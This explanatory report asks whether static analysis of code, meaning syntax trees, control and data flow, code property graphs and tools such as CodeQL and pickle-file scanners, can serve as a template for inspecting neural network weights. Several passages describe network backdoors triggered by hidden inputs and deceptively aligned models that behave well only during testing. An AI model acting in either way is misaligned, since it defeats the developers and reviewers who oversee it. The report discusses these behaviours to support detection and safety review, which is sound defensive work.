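# Syntax-Tree Static Analysis as a Template for Inspecting Neural Networks

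## What a syntax tree is, and what a trained network has instead

Static analysis means drawing conclusions about a computer program from its text, without running the program. Compilers use it to produce efficient code, and security teams use it to look for defects. Commonly, a tool first turns the source code into an abstract syntax tree, which is a tree of the program's statements, expressions and names. It then computes further relations from the tree and checks the result against rules that describe patterns that tend to indicate problems.

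A neural network is also a program, in the broad sense that it turns inputs into outputs by a fixed series of operations. Engineers choose its general shape, but instead of writing it line by line, they use training to set the numbers, called weights, that determine what it computes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of trained networks, which researchers in the field often compare to reverse engineering software. For AI safety, the comparison raises the practical question of whether a reviewer could inspect a network's weights the way a static analysis tool inspects source code, and find the dangerous parts before anyone runs the network.

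### From text to tree

The statement `y = x + 5` is, to begin with, a string of characters. A first pass groups the characters into tokens (`y`, `=`, `x`, `+` and `5`), and a parser then matches the tokens against a grammar, the list of rules that define what the language allows. In the grammar on the Python documentation's *ast* page, one rule makes an assignment out of a list of targets and a value. Another makes a binary operation out of a left expression, an operator and a right expression. For the example, these rules give a small tree:

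```
Assign
├── target: Name y  (store)
└── value:  BinOp
            ├── left:  Name x  (load)
            ├── op:    Add
            └── right: Constant 5
```

The grammar fixes the node types (Assign, BinOp and so on) before anyone writes a program. "Store" and "load" mark whether the statement sets a variable or uses its value. *Abstract syntax tree (AST)*, an entry in the manual for the analysis tool Klocwork, explains that the tree omits parentheses and similar details. The nesting of the nodes already expresses the grouping.

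A carelessly written grammar can allow more than one tree for the same text. *Parsing Expressions*, a chapter of the textbook *Crafting Interpreters*, gives the example `6 / 3 - 1`. If any expression can appear on either side of an operator, a parser can read this as (6 / 3) - 1, which equals 1, or as 6 / (3 - 1), which equals 3. Language designers prevent this by ranking the operators, so that division binds tighter than subtraction and only one tree is possible. The parser must also reject text that doesn't fit the grammar.

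A valid program has one syntax tree, which anyone with the grammar can compute. Python can generate executable code directly from this tree, so the tree contains everything that affects what the program does. The tree does not explicitly show the order in which statements can execute (control flow) or which values can influence later ones (data flow). Analysis tools compute those in a further step.

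### Reading a program and running it

Dynamic analysis, the alternative to static analysis, involves running the program and observing what happens, as in testing. *Static and dynamic analysis* (Ernst, 2003) compares the two. Dynamic analysis is precise because it uses actual values from the runs it observes, but its results may not hold for other runs. Static analysis can cover every run, but its conclusions are less precise. It usually keeps only a simplified description of the program's state, and its conclusions must hold whatever the omitted details are. For example, given a function that returns the absolute value of its argument, a cautious analysis might establish only that the result is never negative, or merely that it is a number.

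Testing `y = x + 5` with x = 2 shows only that y is 7 for that input. Given only that x is not negative, a static analysis can establish that y is at least 5 for every such x. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) explain in *Static Program Analysis* that all interesting questions about the behaviour of programs in common languages are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. An automatic tool therefore has to give approximate answers. With the right approximations, it can still guarantee the absence of an error, which testing cannot.

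### What a network is made of

A simple layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x and computes ReLU(Wx + b). Training sets W, a grid of weights, and b, a list of constants. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The layer's outputs, called activations, become the input to the next layer. Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) describes a typical network as consisting, roughly, of just two alternating operations, matrix multiplication and thresholding at zero. A layer with a single weight of 1 and a single constant of 5 would compute `y = x + 5` for every x above -5.

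Weights stay the same once training ends, while activations exist only when someone runs the network on an input. The distinction between static and dynamic program analysis therefore carries over directly to networks, where analysis is static if it uses only the weights and dynamic if it depends on activations. Most interpretability methods need activations or other internal states from a run. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) is unusual in using neither. Language models received a small network's weights as text and could not run the network, which made the task "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation".

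The standard architecture for language models is the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its parts in a way that suits reverse engineering. Text enters as tokens, which here are words or pieces of words, and the token embedding turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The residual stream is the running total, at each token's position, of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this stream. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It consists of a layer of the kind just described, sometimes with a different threshold function, followed by a second matrix that returns the result to the stream. Researchers call the MLP's individual activations neurons. An unembedding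 matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

Attention heads complicate a static reading. The output of a head at position i is

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j and A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. Training fixes the matrices W_O and W_V. It also fixes the matrices that go into calculating A_ij, but the shares themselves depend on the text, so a head may link two positions in one sentence and leave them unlinked in the next. Code has something similar in an array lookup such as `a[i]`, where the program's text does not settle which element the program will fetch.

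This gives a network a kind of decomposition, since a fixed rule can turn it into a graph of matrices, additions and thresholds without running it. But the architecture determines that graph, and training doesn't change it. If two networks have the same architecture, and one is harmless while the other has a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger), they have the same graph and differ only in their numbers. It is as if all the programs in a language had the same syntax tree and differed only in their constants. Networks also have no counterpart to the syntax error, since any set of numbers of the right shape makes a network that runs.

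Neurons, parameters and attention heads often don't correspond to functional roles, either (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). Researchers have therefore looked for another unit, the feature. A feature is a direction in activation space (in effect, a weighted mix of neurons) that stands for one property, such as the presence of a curve or a car in an image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that weights connect features into circuits, which are subgraphs of the network's computation.

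### Olah's correspondence

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, spelled out the comparison with software in an informal essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). It contains this set of parallels:

| Ordinary software | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Parameters, that is, the trained weights |
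| The real or virtual machine that runs the binary | The network's architecture |
| Contents of memory while the program runs | Activations of a layer |
| A single variable and its place in memory | A neuron, or a direction that stands for a feature |

A program binary is a program compiled into instructions that a machine executes. The comparison with trained networks dates back at least to *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), which likened weights to compiled assembly instructions and neurons to registers or variables.

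Olah takes the parallel seriously because programs and neural networks can both have too many possible inputs to be understood by going through them one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different ten-token prompts, and the number grows exponentially with length. Researchers can study toy networks with few inputs, or a network's behaviour close to one chosen input, but neither approach covers a large network as a whole. Programmers can understand programs with equally vast input spaces because code describes behaviour over the whole space without listing the inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its behaviour, so in principle they could serve the same purpose, "if we can somehow understand them". Olah expects understanding them to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

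The condition is demanding. Olah's essay gives the example of `y = x + 5`, which means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Someone reverse engineering a binary lacks the variable names and may not even know where one variable ends and the next begins. They must divide memory into variables before they can ask what each one represents. Memory in ordinary programs often has a convenient layout, partly because processors work on whole bytes. Olah suggests that functions like ReLU have a comparable effect in neural networks, encouraging features to line up with single neurons. Features often do line up this way, but many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

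Features would then be the variables of a network, but "feature" has no agreed definition, whereas Python's grammar defines exactly what counts as a Name. Olah considers defining a feature as any property of the input that a person can articulate and that the network encodes as a direction, but this would exclude properties for which people have no concept. He also considers counting any function of the input, but then an arbitrary mixture of "car" and "cat" qualifies as well as "car" does. He prefers to say that features are the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed, and concedes that this is fuzzy. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current meanings: single neurons, directions, components of circuits, and entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of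 a few entries from a large learned list. Williams and colleagues add that the word sometimes refers to something inside the network and sometimes to the property of the input that it represents.

In a talk the following year, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Olah pointed out that the parallel with software is incomplete. Software engineers start from a design, write source code and compile it into a binary. A network's design is a training objective, and training turns it directly into parameters, so "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Interpretability then aims to produce something like the missing source code. Asked about this afterwards, Olah said that it need not look like Python. In an image network, a car detector that draws on detectors for windows above and wheels below is already as clear as it can be, once those inputs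 have labels.

In *Software 2.0*, Karpathy had drawn the comparison differently, treating the training data and architecture together as the source code and training as the compiler. On that account every network has source code, but it is of limited help to a reviewer. An ordinary program's source code determines what the program should do on every input, whereas a dataset gives the desired behaviour only for its examples, and networks that fit those examples equally well can behave differently on other inputs.

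Inspecting trained weights is therefore closer to reverse engineering a binary than to parsing source code. Even this comparison may be too optimistic. Most binaries were compiled from source code, so a reverse engineer can be fairly sure that a readable version exists, but nobody can be fairly sure of that for trained weights. Weights that come from a written plan are different. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), AI models wrote a network's weights directly, and models could turn such weights back into a working program.

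### What a safety review needs to find out

A safety reviewer wants to know whether some input leads to harmful behaviour, through which internal steps, and under what condition. For code, the answers can be quite concrete. Suppose a program contains the line `if user == "guest7": delete_all()`. Its syntax tree has an If node whose test is the condition and whose body contains the harmful call. Tracing the variable `user` back to the login form shows which input triggers the call. Testing the program would not reveal the problem unless someone logged in as guest7.

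A backdoor in a network poses the same problem, except that there is no If node to look for. Testing will miss the backdoor unless somebody happens to try the trigger. Barez and colleagues similarly consider the usual behavioural safety measures, such as red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving, not robust to deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training and testing while its aims differ from those its developers intended.

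In the 2023 talk, Olah described the kind of statement that safety most needs, which is that the model will never deliberately do X in any situation it could be in. The best way Olah could offer to establish this was to show that the model has no features that take part in deliberately doing X. This has the form of a sound static analysis, which never misses a violation of the property it checks. Olah called the aim very ambitious and far from possible yet, and named superposition and the size of the models as obstacles.

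### The argument in five premises

The procedure that works on code can work on weights only if five things are true. The list is this report's own; Olah and the other researchers make parts of the argument but do not present it as a list.

1. A network is a program.
2. It splits into units by a fixed rule.
3. One can read the relations between the units without running the network.
4. Those relations add up to the network's behaviour.
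5. There are rules that mark some structures as unsafe.

The first two are hardly in question for ordinary source code, since the grammar and the parser supply the units. The third and fourth hold with the approximations that Møller and Schwartzbach describe, and programmers have written many rules of the fifth kind.

For networks, whether the premises hold depends on the choice of units, and the argument works only if they all hold for the same units. If the units are individual weights and neurons, the second, third and fourth premises hold almost trivially. The architecture fixes the units, the weights give the connections, and together with the architecture's fixed operations they determine the output exactly. But the fifth premise looks hopeless, because an individual number in a matrix is neither safe nor unsafe. If the units are features, a rule about unsafe structures is at least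 conceivable. It might, for example, flag a connection from a feature for some rare phrase to a feature for writing insecure code. But it is no longer obvious that a fixed rule picks out the features, that the weights alone show how they are connected, or that the connections account for everything the network does.

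## How static analysis turns a syntax tree into a security finding

Source code meets the five conditions well enough for working tools to exist, but the syntax tree supplies only part of what those tools need. Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs*, illustrate the steps with a small C function:

```
void foo() {
    int x = source();
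    if (x < MAX) {
        int y = 2 * x;
        sink(y);
    }
}
```

Suppose `source` returns a number received over a network, so an attacker can choose it, and `sink` copies `y` bytes into a fixed-size buffer. A reviewer would want to know whether the attacker's number can determine how much `sink` copies. The text of `foo` doesn't show what the two functions do, so someone has to tell the tool to treat `source` as untrusted and `sink` as sensitive.

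### The tree

A parser turns the function into a tree along these lines:

```
Function foo
├── Declaration int x
│   └── value: Call source
└── If
    ├── test: x < MAX
    └── body
        ├── Declaration int y
        │   └── value: 2 * x
        └── Call sink
            └── argument: y
```

Joern's *Syntax-Tree Queries*, a documentation page for an open-source analysis tool, works through searches on the same function. One query finds each call to `source`, climbs to the assignment around it and returns the variable on the left, `x`. Another finds functions that call `source` but have no condition mentioning `MAX`. It correctly skips `foo`, but it would also skip a function that calls `sink` before comparing `x` with `MAX`, because it checks only whether the comparison appears somewhere in the function.

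The tree does allow some conclusions about execution order. The call to `sink` sits inside the `if`, so the program must evaluate the condition before making the call. But this inference can fail in C, because a `goto` elsewhere in the function can jump to a labelled line inside the body of the `if` and skip the condition.

### Names and types

The name `x` appears in three places in the tree, but so far these are just nodes with the same label. Name resolution connects each use of a name to its declaration, usually the one in the innermost enclosing block that declares it. If the body of the `if` began with a new declaration of `x`, the `x` in `2 * x` would refer to that variable instead, although the expression would look the same. The tool also has to match the names `source` and `sink` to function definitions, which may be in other files.

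`x` and `y` are also declared as signed integers, so the test `x < MAX` lets through every negative number. If `x` is -1, then `y` is -2, and if `sink` converts its argument to an unsigned 32-bit length, -2 becomes 4,294,967,294. The check on `x` also does not keep `y` below `MAX`. If `MAX` is 100, for example, `x` can be 99 and `y` can be 198.

Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a flaw of this sort in libssh2, a library for encrypted connections. The code read a 32-bit length from the network, added 1 and allocated that many bytes. At the largest possible length, the sum wrapped around to zero, so the program allocated almost no memory and then copied the full amount of data into it. The flaw would not have existed if the length had been 16 bits. A security researcher had found it by searching the source text for arithmetic inside allocation calls, but that search could not show whether an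 attacker controlled the length or whether the program had checked it.

### Control flow

A control-flow graph has a node for each statement and each condition, and its edges show what can execute next:

```
entry → int x = source() → x < MAX
x < MAX  —true→   int y = 2 * x → sink(y) → exit
x < MAX  —false→  exit
```

Yamaguchi and colleagues build the control flow graph from the syntax tree in two passes. The first handles structured statements such as `if`, `while` and `for`, and the second corrects the result for `goto`, `break` and `continue`. A tool can then check whether the graph contains any route from `source` to `sink` that skips the comparison. The graph for `foo` has no such route, but if a function made the comparison too late, its graph would have one and the tool would find it.

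### Data dependences

The control-flow graph still does not show that the number passed to `sink` came from `source`. For that, the tool works out which assignments can still be in force at each statement, a standard compiler calculation called reaching definitions. For every statement n it computes two sets:

IN(n) = the union of OUT(p) over all statements p that can come directly before n

OUT(n) = gen(n) ∪ (IN(n) − kill(n))

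Here gen(n) contains any assignment that n makes, and kill(n) contains the other assignments to the same variable, which n overwrites. The tool starts with empty sets and repeats the calculation until nothing changes. It always stops because the sets only grow and the program has a finite number of assignments.

In `foo`, the assignment `x = source()` reaches both the comparison and the multiplication, and `y = 2 * x` reaches the call to `sink`. The tool draws a data-dependence edge for each of these three uses. It also draws control-dependence edges from the comparison to the two statements that run only if it is true. These edges form the program dependence graph.

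Inserting the line `x = 0;` just before the multiplication would add one small branch to the tree. It would also remove the dependence graph's edge from `source` to the multiplication, because the assignment overwrites the attacker's number, so there would no longer be a problem to report.

### Why the tree is enough to derive the rest

A tool can compute control flow and data flow from the tree because the language fixes what every kind of node means. A few rules for C cover most of `foo`:

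| Construct | What executes next | What it reads and writes |
|---|---|---|
| `v = e` | The following statement | Reads the variables in `e`, then overwrites `v` |
| `if (c) S` | `S` if `c` is true, otherwise whatever follows | Reads the variables in `c` |
| `while (c) S` | `S` and then `c` again if `c` is true, otherwise whatever follows | Reads the variables in `c` |
| `goto L` | The statement labelled `L` | Nothing |

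Someone writes these rules once per language, and they apply to every program in it. The tree does not contain them. For instance, Python and C give `2 * x` the same tree, but in Python an integer can grow as large as memory allows. In C, doubling a large signed integer can exceed the range of its type, and the language standard leaves the result undefined. A tool that applied Python's rules to C code would miss every integer overflow.

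A neural network's architecture specifies how values flow between neurons, as a language definition does for code, so a tool can derive data-flow edges just as mechanically. But these edges rule out few dependencies. In code, most pairs of statements have no edge between them, so a reviewer tracing one value can ignore most of the program. In a network, a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights, and ordinary training sets few of them to exactly zero, so nearly every output depends at least slightly on every input.

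### One graph and one query

Yamaguchi and colleagues' main idea was to join the tree, the control-flow graph and the program dependence graph into a code property graph. All three have a node for each statement and condition, and only the tree has further nodes, for the parts of statements. The joint graph therefore keeps the tree's nodes and takes the edges of all three:

V = V_tree

E = E_tree ∪ E_control flow ∪ E_dependence

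Labels distinguish the kinds of edge, and one pair of nodes can have several edges between them. Such graphs can also be built from code other than source text. The LLVM Project (2021), which maintains widely used compiler tools, describes software that builds them from LLVM bitcode, a form that programs take partway through compilation.

A query on the graph starts from one set of nodes and moves along chosen edges to another. The most useful kind for security traces "taint", meaning the influence of untrusted data. The analyst describes the sources, the sensitive operations (sinks) and the checks that make data safe (sanitisers). For `foo`, the query would be roughly:

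```
start at:   the argument of every call to sink
follow:     data-dependence edges backwards
stop at:    calls to source
discard:    any route on which the program always
            checks the variable before using it
```

Without the last line, the query reports the path `x = source()` → `y = 2 * x` → `sink(y)`. With it, the result depends on what the analyst accepts as a check. Yamaguchi and colleagues' query for buffer overflows in Linux counts any comparison involving the length, so `x < MAX` is a sanitiser and the tool does not report `foo`, even though the check lets negative numbers through. They accept that some such checks are wrong, and treat the rule as a compromise between false alarms and missed defects.

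### What each representation can detect

To test the approach, Yamaguchi and colleagues converted the Linux kernel into a graph of 52 million nodes and 87 million edges, which took 110 minutes on a laptop. Four queries then ran in under 40 seconds and led to 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The query for buffer overflows returned eleven functions, seven of them vulnerable. Two of the other queries targeted flaws specific to kernels, such as letting a user map arbitrary physical memory, so knowledge of the kernel also contributed to the result.

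The researchers also sorted all 88 kernel vulnerabilities reported in 2012 into 12 types and worked out which parts of the graph a query needs to describe each type. The numbers in brackets are how many of the 88 belong to each type.

| Representation | Types that a query can describe |
|---|---|
| Tree alone | Insecure arguments (1) |
| Tree and dependences | Insecure arguments, missing permission checks (6), division by zero (3), some buffer overflows (16) |
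| Tree and control flow | Insecure arguments, resource leaks (10), some uses of memory after its release (3) |
| All three | All the types above, plus memory disclosures (21), null pointer dereferences (8), integer overflows (3) and integer type errors (1) |
| None of these | Design errors (10), race conditions (6) |

Queries on the tree alone can still narrow a search, for example by listing every call that computes an allocation size inside its argument, but they often produce many false alarms. Race conditions are hard to express as queries because the outcome depends on the timing of concurrent processes at run time. Design errors are hard to express because a query would need details of what the designers intended. This second problem matters more for AI safety, where a network's training data gives those details only for its examples.

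A more recent experiment measured what each kind of edge contributes when a machine-learning model, instead of an analyst, finds the patterns. For *A Comparative Study of Program Graph Effectiveness for Binary Vulnerability Detection*, Kadoshnikov, Izurieta and Revelle (2026) trained graph neural networks, which take a graph as input, to recognise types of vulnerability in compiled programs. They kept the nodes and architecture the same, varied the edges, and ran each version 50 times. They scored each version by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The tree alone scored 0.75, control flow alone 0.71 and data dependences alone 0.20. The tree with control flow scored 0.94, and adding data dependences raised this to 0.95, which was not a statistically significant difference.

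Control flow adds a lot to the tree in both studies, while data dependences matter much less in the second. This may be partly due to the test data, a synthetic collection called Juliet that contains many near-duplicate functions. The classifiers scored as high as 0.95 on race conditions, which Yamaguchi and colleagues could not describe with queries, so the classifiers may have recognised how Juliet's test cases are constructed. Kadoshnikov and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real programs.

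Their experiment is also relevant to Olah's comparison of weights with a program binary. Binary Ninja, a reverse-engineering tool, recovered usable trees and control-flow graphs from the compiled programs, even though compilation discards information. It could do this because every machine instruction has a documented meaning and compilers translate source code in fairly regular ways. Training has no comparable regularity that a tool could use to work backward from the weights.

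### Soundness and Rice's theorem

A false alarm, or false positive, is an alert for a defect that does not exist. A missed defect, or false negative, is a defect that triggers no alert. For the property it checks, a sound analysis misses no defects and a complete one raises no false alarms. Simon Fraser University's lecture slides *Static Analysis and Dataflow Analysis* link soundness to overapproximation (allowing for more behaviour than the program has) and completeness to underapproximation. Either guarantee is trivial to achieve alone, since a tool can be sound by flagging every line or complete by flagging nothing.

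Rice's theorem, from 1953, explains why tools for general programs can't have both. It is the precise form of the undecidability result that Møller and Schwartzbach cite, and covers every property of a program's behaviour except trivial ones (true of all programs or of none). The argument for the example at hand is short. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether untrusted data ever reaches `sink` when a program runs. Take any program `p` that does not itself call `sink`, with an input `i`, and give the checker this function:

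```
void test() {
    p(i);
    sink(source());
}
```

Untrusted data reaches `sink` if and only if `p` halts on input `i`. The checker would therefore have to decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

Lecture notes from the University of Oregon conclude that an analysis can therefore have only two of three properties at once: being automatic, being certain to terminate and giving exact answers. A query on a code property graph is automatic and always terminates, but it is not exact. An algorithm can always determine whether the graph contains a suitable path, but the result only approximates how the program behaves. For `test`, the query reports a path whether or not `p` ever finishes.

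Despite the theorem, people can prove things about individual programs, build sound tools that raise some false alarms, or restrict the programs a tool analyses. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* describes an analyser for a specific class of programs and properties that aims for few or no false alarms. This precision matters because, at a 5% false-alarm rate on a few hundred thousand lines of code, checking the alarms by hand would take several person-years.

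A static analyzer can also give up soundness and instead guarantee that its alerts are real. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector (2018)* proves this, under simplifying assumptions about how programs run, for a close relative of RacerD, a tool that Facebook used to find race conditions. The guarantee helps developers who want to fix bugs, but a report with no races is no evidence that the program is safe.

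Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run for an unlimited time. A single pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps, and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs of a given size. The theorem therefore does not rule out exact answers about such a pass, although finding them may take too much computation to be practical.

### Code that resists analysis

Some language features hide the very relations that the graphs should contain. Four cause most of the difficulty:

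- A pointer holds the address of a variable. After `int *p = &x;`, the statement `*p = 5;` changes `x` without mentioning it. If the tool cannot tell which variable a pointer refers to, it has to allow for several.
- With dynamic dispatch, a call such as `channel.send(y)` runs a different method depending on what kind of object `channel` is at that moment. One line of code may have dozens of possible targets.
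- Reflection lets a program look up a method by name while it runs. Smaragdakis and Kastrinis (2018), in *Defensive Points-To Analysis*, give a two-line Java example in which a string variable holds the name of the method to call.
- The `eval` function, found in JavaScript and Python, executes a string as code. If the program assembles the string at run time, there is no tree for that code beforehand.

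A tool can account for everything a program might do (a sound analysis), which leads to false alarms, or ignore some possibilities and miss defects. A sound analysis of `eval` would have to assume that it could change any variable and run any function, so practical tools commonly treat it as doing nothing. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Vardoulakis and colleagues, 2015) popularised the word "soundy" for analyses that treat most of a language soundly but deliberately leave out a few features that experts know about. Yannis Smaragdakis, a co-author, states in lecture slides that no practical whole-program analysis is fully sound, and that published soundness proofs cover only a limited part of the language. Research on Android apps presented at the software-testing conference ISSTA in 2024 found that no existing approach significantly improves soundness, including approaches designed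 specifically for reflection.

### How well real analysers perform

CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, stores a program as a database and runs queries over the program's syntax, control flow and data flow. According to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.0* (2026), CodeQL's default set has 491 security queries that cover 166 catalogued types of weakness.

Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, tested CodeQL and two other analysers on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half with a known vulnerability and half with the repair. They counted a snapshot as flagged if the tool gave at least one relevant warning anywhere in the files that the repair changed.

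| Tool and release | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Repaired snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

If the tools were responding to the vulnerabilities, they would flag the vulnerable snapshots more often than the repaired ones. Only the 2024 release of Infer did so substantially. Newer versions of CodeQL gave more warnings on both vulnerable and repaired snapshots. The right-hand column only approximates a false-alarm rate, because a repaired file can contain another genuine defect. The left-hand column probably overstates detection. When Tang and colleagues examined selected cases where a tool's score on a project had fallen most sharply, only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620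 Infer findings touched a line that the repair had changed.

In one case, a version of CodeQL warned about a possible overflow in a line of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, and the warning counted as a detection. The actual flaw was in how HAProxy handled an empty header. The repair didn't change the flagged line, so CodeQL gave the same warning afterward. Semgrep's logs also showed parsing problems or timeouts in 79% of its runs, although it reported success every time.

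Results for Java are similar. In *QLCoder (2025)*, CodeQL's general queries detected 20% of 130 known vulnerabilities, with an average precision of 0.055. The paper's system generates a separate query for each known vulnerability, and for 53.4% of them the query detected the flaw and did not report it in the repaired version. The underlying graphs therefore often hold enough information to detect flaws that the general queries miss. But writing a rule for a known flaw is much easier than anticipating an unknown one.

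In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of Java projects and studied the ten queries that raised the most false alarms. These queries produced 19,456 false alarms and only eight true positives. An alert counted as a true positive only if it matched the vulnerability on record. The researchers reviewed 500 of the false alarms by hand. In 36.6% of them, CodeQL missed a check or other constraint that made the data safe. In another 29.4%, the code ran somewhere harmless, such as in a test, and in 27.6%, CodeQL treated a trusted source as one that an attacker controls.

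In most of these cases, the tool can parse the code but lacks information that isn't in the definition of Java, such as who can edit a configuration file or whether a function called `normalise` makes a path safe. Sajadi and colleagues added such information to the queries, which removed 81.8% of the false alarms they had reviewed. Across all the alerts from the ten queries, the same changes removed only 15.8% of the reported paths and locations, because much of the information applied to a single project.

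False alarms also take up companies' time. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 433 alerts from an analyser that Tencent had built for its own code. Reviewers had judged 328 of them (76%) to be false, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. Combining language models with static analysis removed 94–98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real bugs, for at most 12 cents an alert. Language models can evidently supply some of the context that the rules lack.

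The tools still find real defects. *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects (2023)* used CodeQL to find those defects in open-source software for embedded devices. The 18 kernel vulnerabilities were in code that several companies regularly audit. But finding many defects doesn't show that none remain. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities (2026)*, a survey of 246 security analysers, found that researchers have shown only a minority of the detected problems to be exploitable. It also found that nearly all the developers evaluated their tools on their own benchmarks, which makes the tools hard to compare.

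### What the template consists of

The template for inspecting networks is therefore a tree, a set of relations derived from the known meaning of each construct, and a list of rules about which patterns are dangerous. Analysts can write the rules by hand, derive them from past vulnerabilities or infer them from the code itself, as Yamaguchi (2015) notes in a thesis that extends the work on code property graphs.

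Rules for code depend on elements that mean the same thing in different programs. For example, a query about `memcpy`, the standard C function for copying memory, works on programs that its author has never seen. Neurons have no such shared meaning. If engineers train the same architecture twice from different random starting weights, neuron 300 of layer 12 will generally respond to different things in the two networks, so a rule written about that neuron in one network is meaningless in the other. A reusable rule for networks would require units that can be recognised from one network to the next.

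## Scanning a model's code and files

A published model usually comes with ordinary code. Function names in that code mean the same thing in every file, so a scanner can rely on them and syntax-tree analysis applies directly. The code can contain malware or simple mistakes, and several tools look for both.

### Code, graph and checkpoint

Consider a small network that turns four numbers into a score. An engineer might define its architecture in Python with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library:

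```
class Scorer(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.first = nn.Linear(4, 2)
        self.second = nn.Linear(2, 1)

    def forward(self, x):
        return self.second(relu(self.first(x)))
```

This text has a syntax tree like any other Python program. It fixes the number and sizes of the layers but not the weights.

The engineer can also export the network as a computation graph, in which every node is an operation from a published list. The documentation for ONNX, an open format for such graphs, uses nodes like these:

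```
x → MatMul W1 → Add b1 → Relu → MatMul W2 → Add b2 → score
```

An ONNX file can also store the weights, as constants attached to the graph.

The checkpoint is the file that holds the trained weights. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes its layout, which for this network would be roughly:

```
scorer.pt
├── data.pkl    names, shapes, how to rebuild the object
└── data/
    ├── 0       W1 (8 numbers)
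    ├── 1       b1 (2 numbers)
    ├── 2       W2 (2 numbers)
    └── 3       b2 (1 number)
```

Static analysis of the Python code can find mismatched shapes. If the second layer were `nn.Linear(3, 1)`, it would need three inputs but get two, and the program would stop with an error. *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors* (2021) describes a tool that predicts such errors in PyTorch training code before it runs. A tensor is a grid of numbers. But some mistakes don't change the shapes. *Gradual Tensor Shape Checking* (2022) gives the example of swapping the height and width of square images, which causes no error but makes the network perform worse.

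### Pickle files that run code

The file `data.pkl` is a bigger security problem. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file is a small program. According to Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021), the virtual machine that runs it has no conditionals, loops or arithmetic, but it can import and call any Python function. A malicious file can therefore run commands on a computer as soon as someone loads the model.

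The security company Trail of Bits built Fickling, which turns a pickle file into a Python syntax tree without running the file. In the example on PyPI's *Fickling* page, a saved list of four numbers becomes an Assign node whose value is a List with four Constant leaves.

A pickle file's control flow is trivial because its instructions run once each, in order. The functions it calls are harder to analyze, since they are ordinary Python and can do anything. Most scanners classify a file by the names of those functions. Some block a list of forbidden names, but such a list can never be complete. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the alternative, which is to allow only the names on a list and block all others. The company compiled its list from 3,000 files in popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. In its own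 benchmark, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones.

Independent tests were less favourable. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) ran four static scanners on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files collected in *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), and on 41 malicious models from a search of 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face.

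| Scanner | Missed, of 84 malicious files | False alarms, of 252 harmless files | Detected, of 41 malicious uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 33 |

One of the 84 malicious files turned out to be harmless, so every scanner's count of misses is one too high. The 41 uploads in the right-hand column are a biased sample, because Ali and Case found them with their own tool, ModelShield, and the column cannot include anything ModelShield missed.

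ModelShield uses dynamic analysis, which means it runs each model and monitors what the model does to the computer. It raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. Of those 37, 23 ran without doing anything harmful (some only printed a message, for example), and most of the others failed to run in the test environment. One of the 41 uploads gave its author remote control of any computer that loaded it, and users downloaded it 108 times in the three days before ModelShield flagged it.

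Malicious uploads are rare, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real detections. When Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on 10,000 of the models, the scanners flagged a total of 565, of which only eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight.

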